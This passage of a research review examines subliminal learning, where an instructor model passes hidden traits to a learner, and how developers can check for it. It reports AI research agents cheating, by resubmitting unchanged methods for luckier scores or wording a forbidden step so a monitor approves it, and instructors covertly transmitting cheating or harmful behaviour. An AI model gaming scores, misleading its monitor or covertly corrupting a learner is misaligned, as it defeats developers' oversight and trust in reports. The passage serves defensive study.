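A further check of the full records found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or described a forbidden step so that the monitor would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor also uses the same model as the agents, so it may share some of their blind spots.

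In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the early version to 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The comparison makes Sonnet 5's result look better than it is, because its task was to raise the score on this same audit.

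The ban on text from the agent blocks the most direct route for subliminal learning, although Chen and colleagues adopted it to ensure that gains came from the method itself. An agent can still influence the learner through its choice of examples or training objective, and Saha and colleagues' instructor caused harm through selection alone.

### Checking the instructor

The most direct check is to test the learner on problems not used in its training. This would catch antidistillation, which lowers the learner's accuracy, but a test covering only mathematics would miss a tendency to cheat at chess. Testing for the instructor's exact trait may not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that learners often pick up related traits. Examining the instructor is no substitute for testing the learner. Tang and colleagues found that instructors with similar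 preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the instructors' own training documents had expressed the preference.

Control learners make these tests easier to interpret. A developer trains a second learner in the same way, but with a clean instructor, and compares the two learners. In the chess experiment, training on numbers from control instructors slightly reduced cheating, so a comparison with the original model alone would have understated the cheating instructor's effect. But the developer has to know that the second instructor is clean, because the comparison would not reveal a trait that both instructors inherited from a common ancestor. The comparison also covers only the behaviours the developer decides to measure, and training the second learner roughly doubles the cost.

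Using an instructor with a different starting model than the learner's offers some protection. When Dubiński and colleagues used their letter-counting instructor to teach a model from another family, the learner scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the learner's score to 80.9%, so it was capable of acquiring the skill. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this protection is less reliable for on-policy distillation. A different starting model also does nothing against deliberate harm, since antidistillation worked on a learner from another family.

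Filtering the teaching data removes explicit references to a trait and could catch garbled reasoning, but a trait can survive in patterns no reader would notice. Tang and colleagues replaced an instructor's number sequences with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. These random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

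Text filters also don't check the instructor's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, a learner can write a passage that mentions no animals while the instructor's scores still make "bear" a more likely next word. Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the scoring, in a version that used only the instructor's ten most likely tokens. This sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it when both models had the same starting point. It also required knowing that the trait concerned animals. Kitkana and Arora, who removed part of each update, likewise had to know which ability to look for.

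*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examines changes in the learner's parameters to identify the traits it acquired, without using the teaching data. A developer could use such a method when the data look harmless and nobody knows which behaviour to test for.
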